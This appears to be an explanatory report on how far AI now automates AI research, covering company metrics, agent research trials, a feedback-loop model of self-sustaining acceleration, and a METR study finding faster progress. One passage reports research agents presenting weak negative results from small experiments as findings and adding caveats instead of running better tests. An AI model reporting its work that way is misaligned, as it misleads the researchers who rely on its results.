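The companies' own measures of research automation have risen quickly. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In September, Anthropic said Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

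OpenAI announced in September that, by its own assessment, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure results.

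Counting code has a similar weakness. Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Programming is also only part of the job. Suppose it takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 8 times faster. The same work then takes

0.5 + 0.5 / 8 = 0.5625

of the original time, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the speedup couldn't exceed 2. Anthropic has run into this limit itself, as people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

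Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, is more optimistic. He argues that 8 times as much code implies that each researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic also asked 130 research employees in March 2026 how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI increases their output. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

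### Research with and without a fixed score

Anthropic let Claude agents run a research project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

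Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without such a score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments, and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

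The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the original authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings.

More time and money would probably not have helped, since both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use and stopped with hours left. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents had the tools to run a better experiment, but they didn't recognize that they needed one and responded by adding caveats to their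 findings.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first model's scaffold is unlikely to be the main cause. They plan to test newer models.

The earlier work they survey also fits this pattern. Agents have beaten human experts at several tasks with a fixed measure, including one attempt at NanoGPT in which another group's agents ran a large automated search. Running code gives an agent quick, reliable feedback when a number defines success, but it helps much less with deciding what to measure.

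Anthropic's data contain some evidence that this judgment is improving. The company took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another model, which knew how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, five months earlier. But on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

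### When a loop sustains itself

Easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort, so faster research doesn't by itself keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback from better models has to be to overcome this. Progress would then keep speeding up even if the company added no staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model follows a loop with three links, starting from algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles if a new method halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

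- c is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by 1%.
- b is the percentage by which research effort rises for each additional ECI point, because better models do more of the work.
- a is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.

Acceleration sustains itself if

a · b · c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a at 1 and c at 0.065. The condition then becomes b > 1 / 0.065, or about 15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

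Their rough estimate of b is only 9. It comes from assuming that AI gave engineers no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared and a fourfold benefit 16 ECI points later, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Suppose someone finds a method that raises efficiency by 1%. The next model gains 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 0.59% and eventually efficiency by another 0.59%. The next round adds 0.34%, then 0.2%, and so on. Including the original 1%, the gains total about 2.4%, so the feedback more than doubles the original improvement before dying out.

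If b were 20, the rounds would instead add 1%, 1.3%, 1.7% and 2.2%, each larger than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. According to the paper, progress can be rapid even while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

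The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on uncertain inputs. The fourfold benefit is probably too high, which would make b smaller still. But 9 is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value has been rising. The estimate of a matters just as much. They get 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but they also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, a would be

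ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

and the threshold for b would fall to about 7, below the estimated 9. The loop would then already sustain itself. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop above the threshold can stall. Suppose training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI improves only one of them. Once that process is almost free, the total cost has fallen by about half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in such spurts, because AI helps most where results are easy to check. The loop could also weaken if data or computing power for experiments runs short, or if new methods work only in larger training runs.

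Other loops could strengthen this one. For example, better models earn money that pays for more computing power. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced explosive growth within six years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can't become infinitely fast unless the time needed to go around the loop shrinks toward zero. That is hard to imagine while a new model takes weeks or months to train.

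### Has progress become faster?

The best recent evidence comes from an 11-week METR study inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup, and estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

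A faster rise in scores doesn't prove that AI is doing the research, because a new kind of model could also cause it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found an acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR considered similar explanations and thought that new data, new staff or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

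In August, Anthropic had said that its models had not yet reached a threshold it set for itself, which is speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's central figures are consistent with that. If AI caused 80% of the increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. But METR's wider range for the overall speedup goes up to 3, and at that speedup the models would have crossed the threshold.

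Anthropic's employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress 1.9 times as fast is a small gain by comparison. Either the employees greatly overestimate the benefit, or research depends mostly on things that AI hasn't sped up, such as computing power and the choice of experiments. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop progress over the next year, so overestimation probably explains much of the gap.

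The trend in these answers is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the estimate of 9. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half the benefit. If research effort doubled between the two models, the loop would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold provided the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points better. But research effort probably rose less than employees' productivity, because it also depends on computing power.

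People still direct the work. METR found that most of the acceleration came from researchers using models as assistants, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. The published results show a single shift from a slower steady rise to a faster one. In a self-sustaining loop, the scores would keep accelerating even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and computing power.
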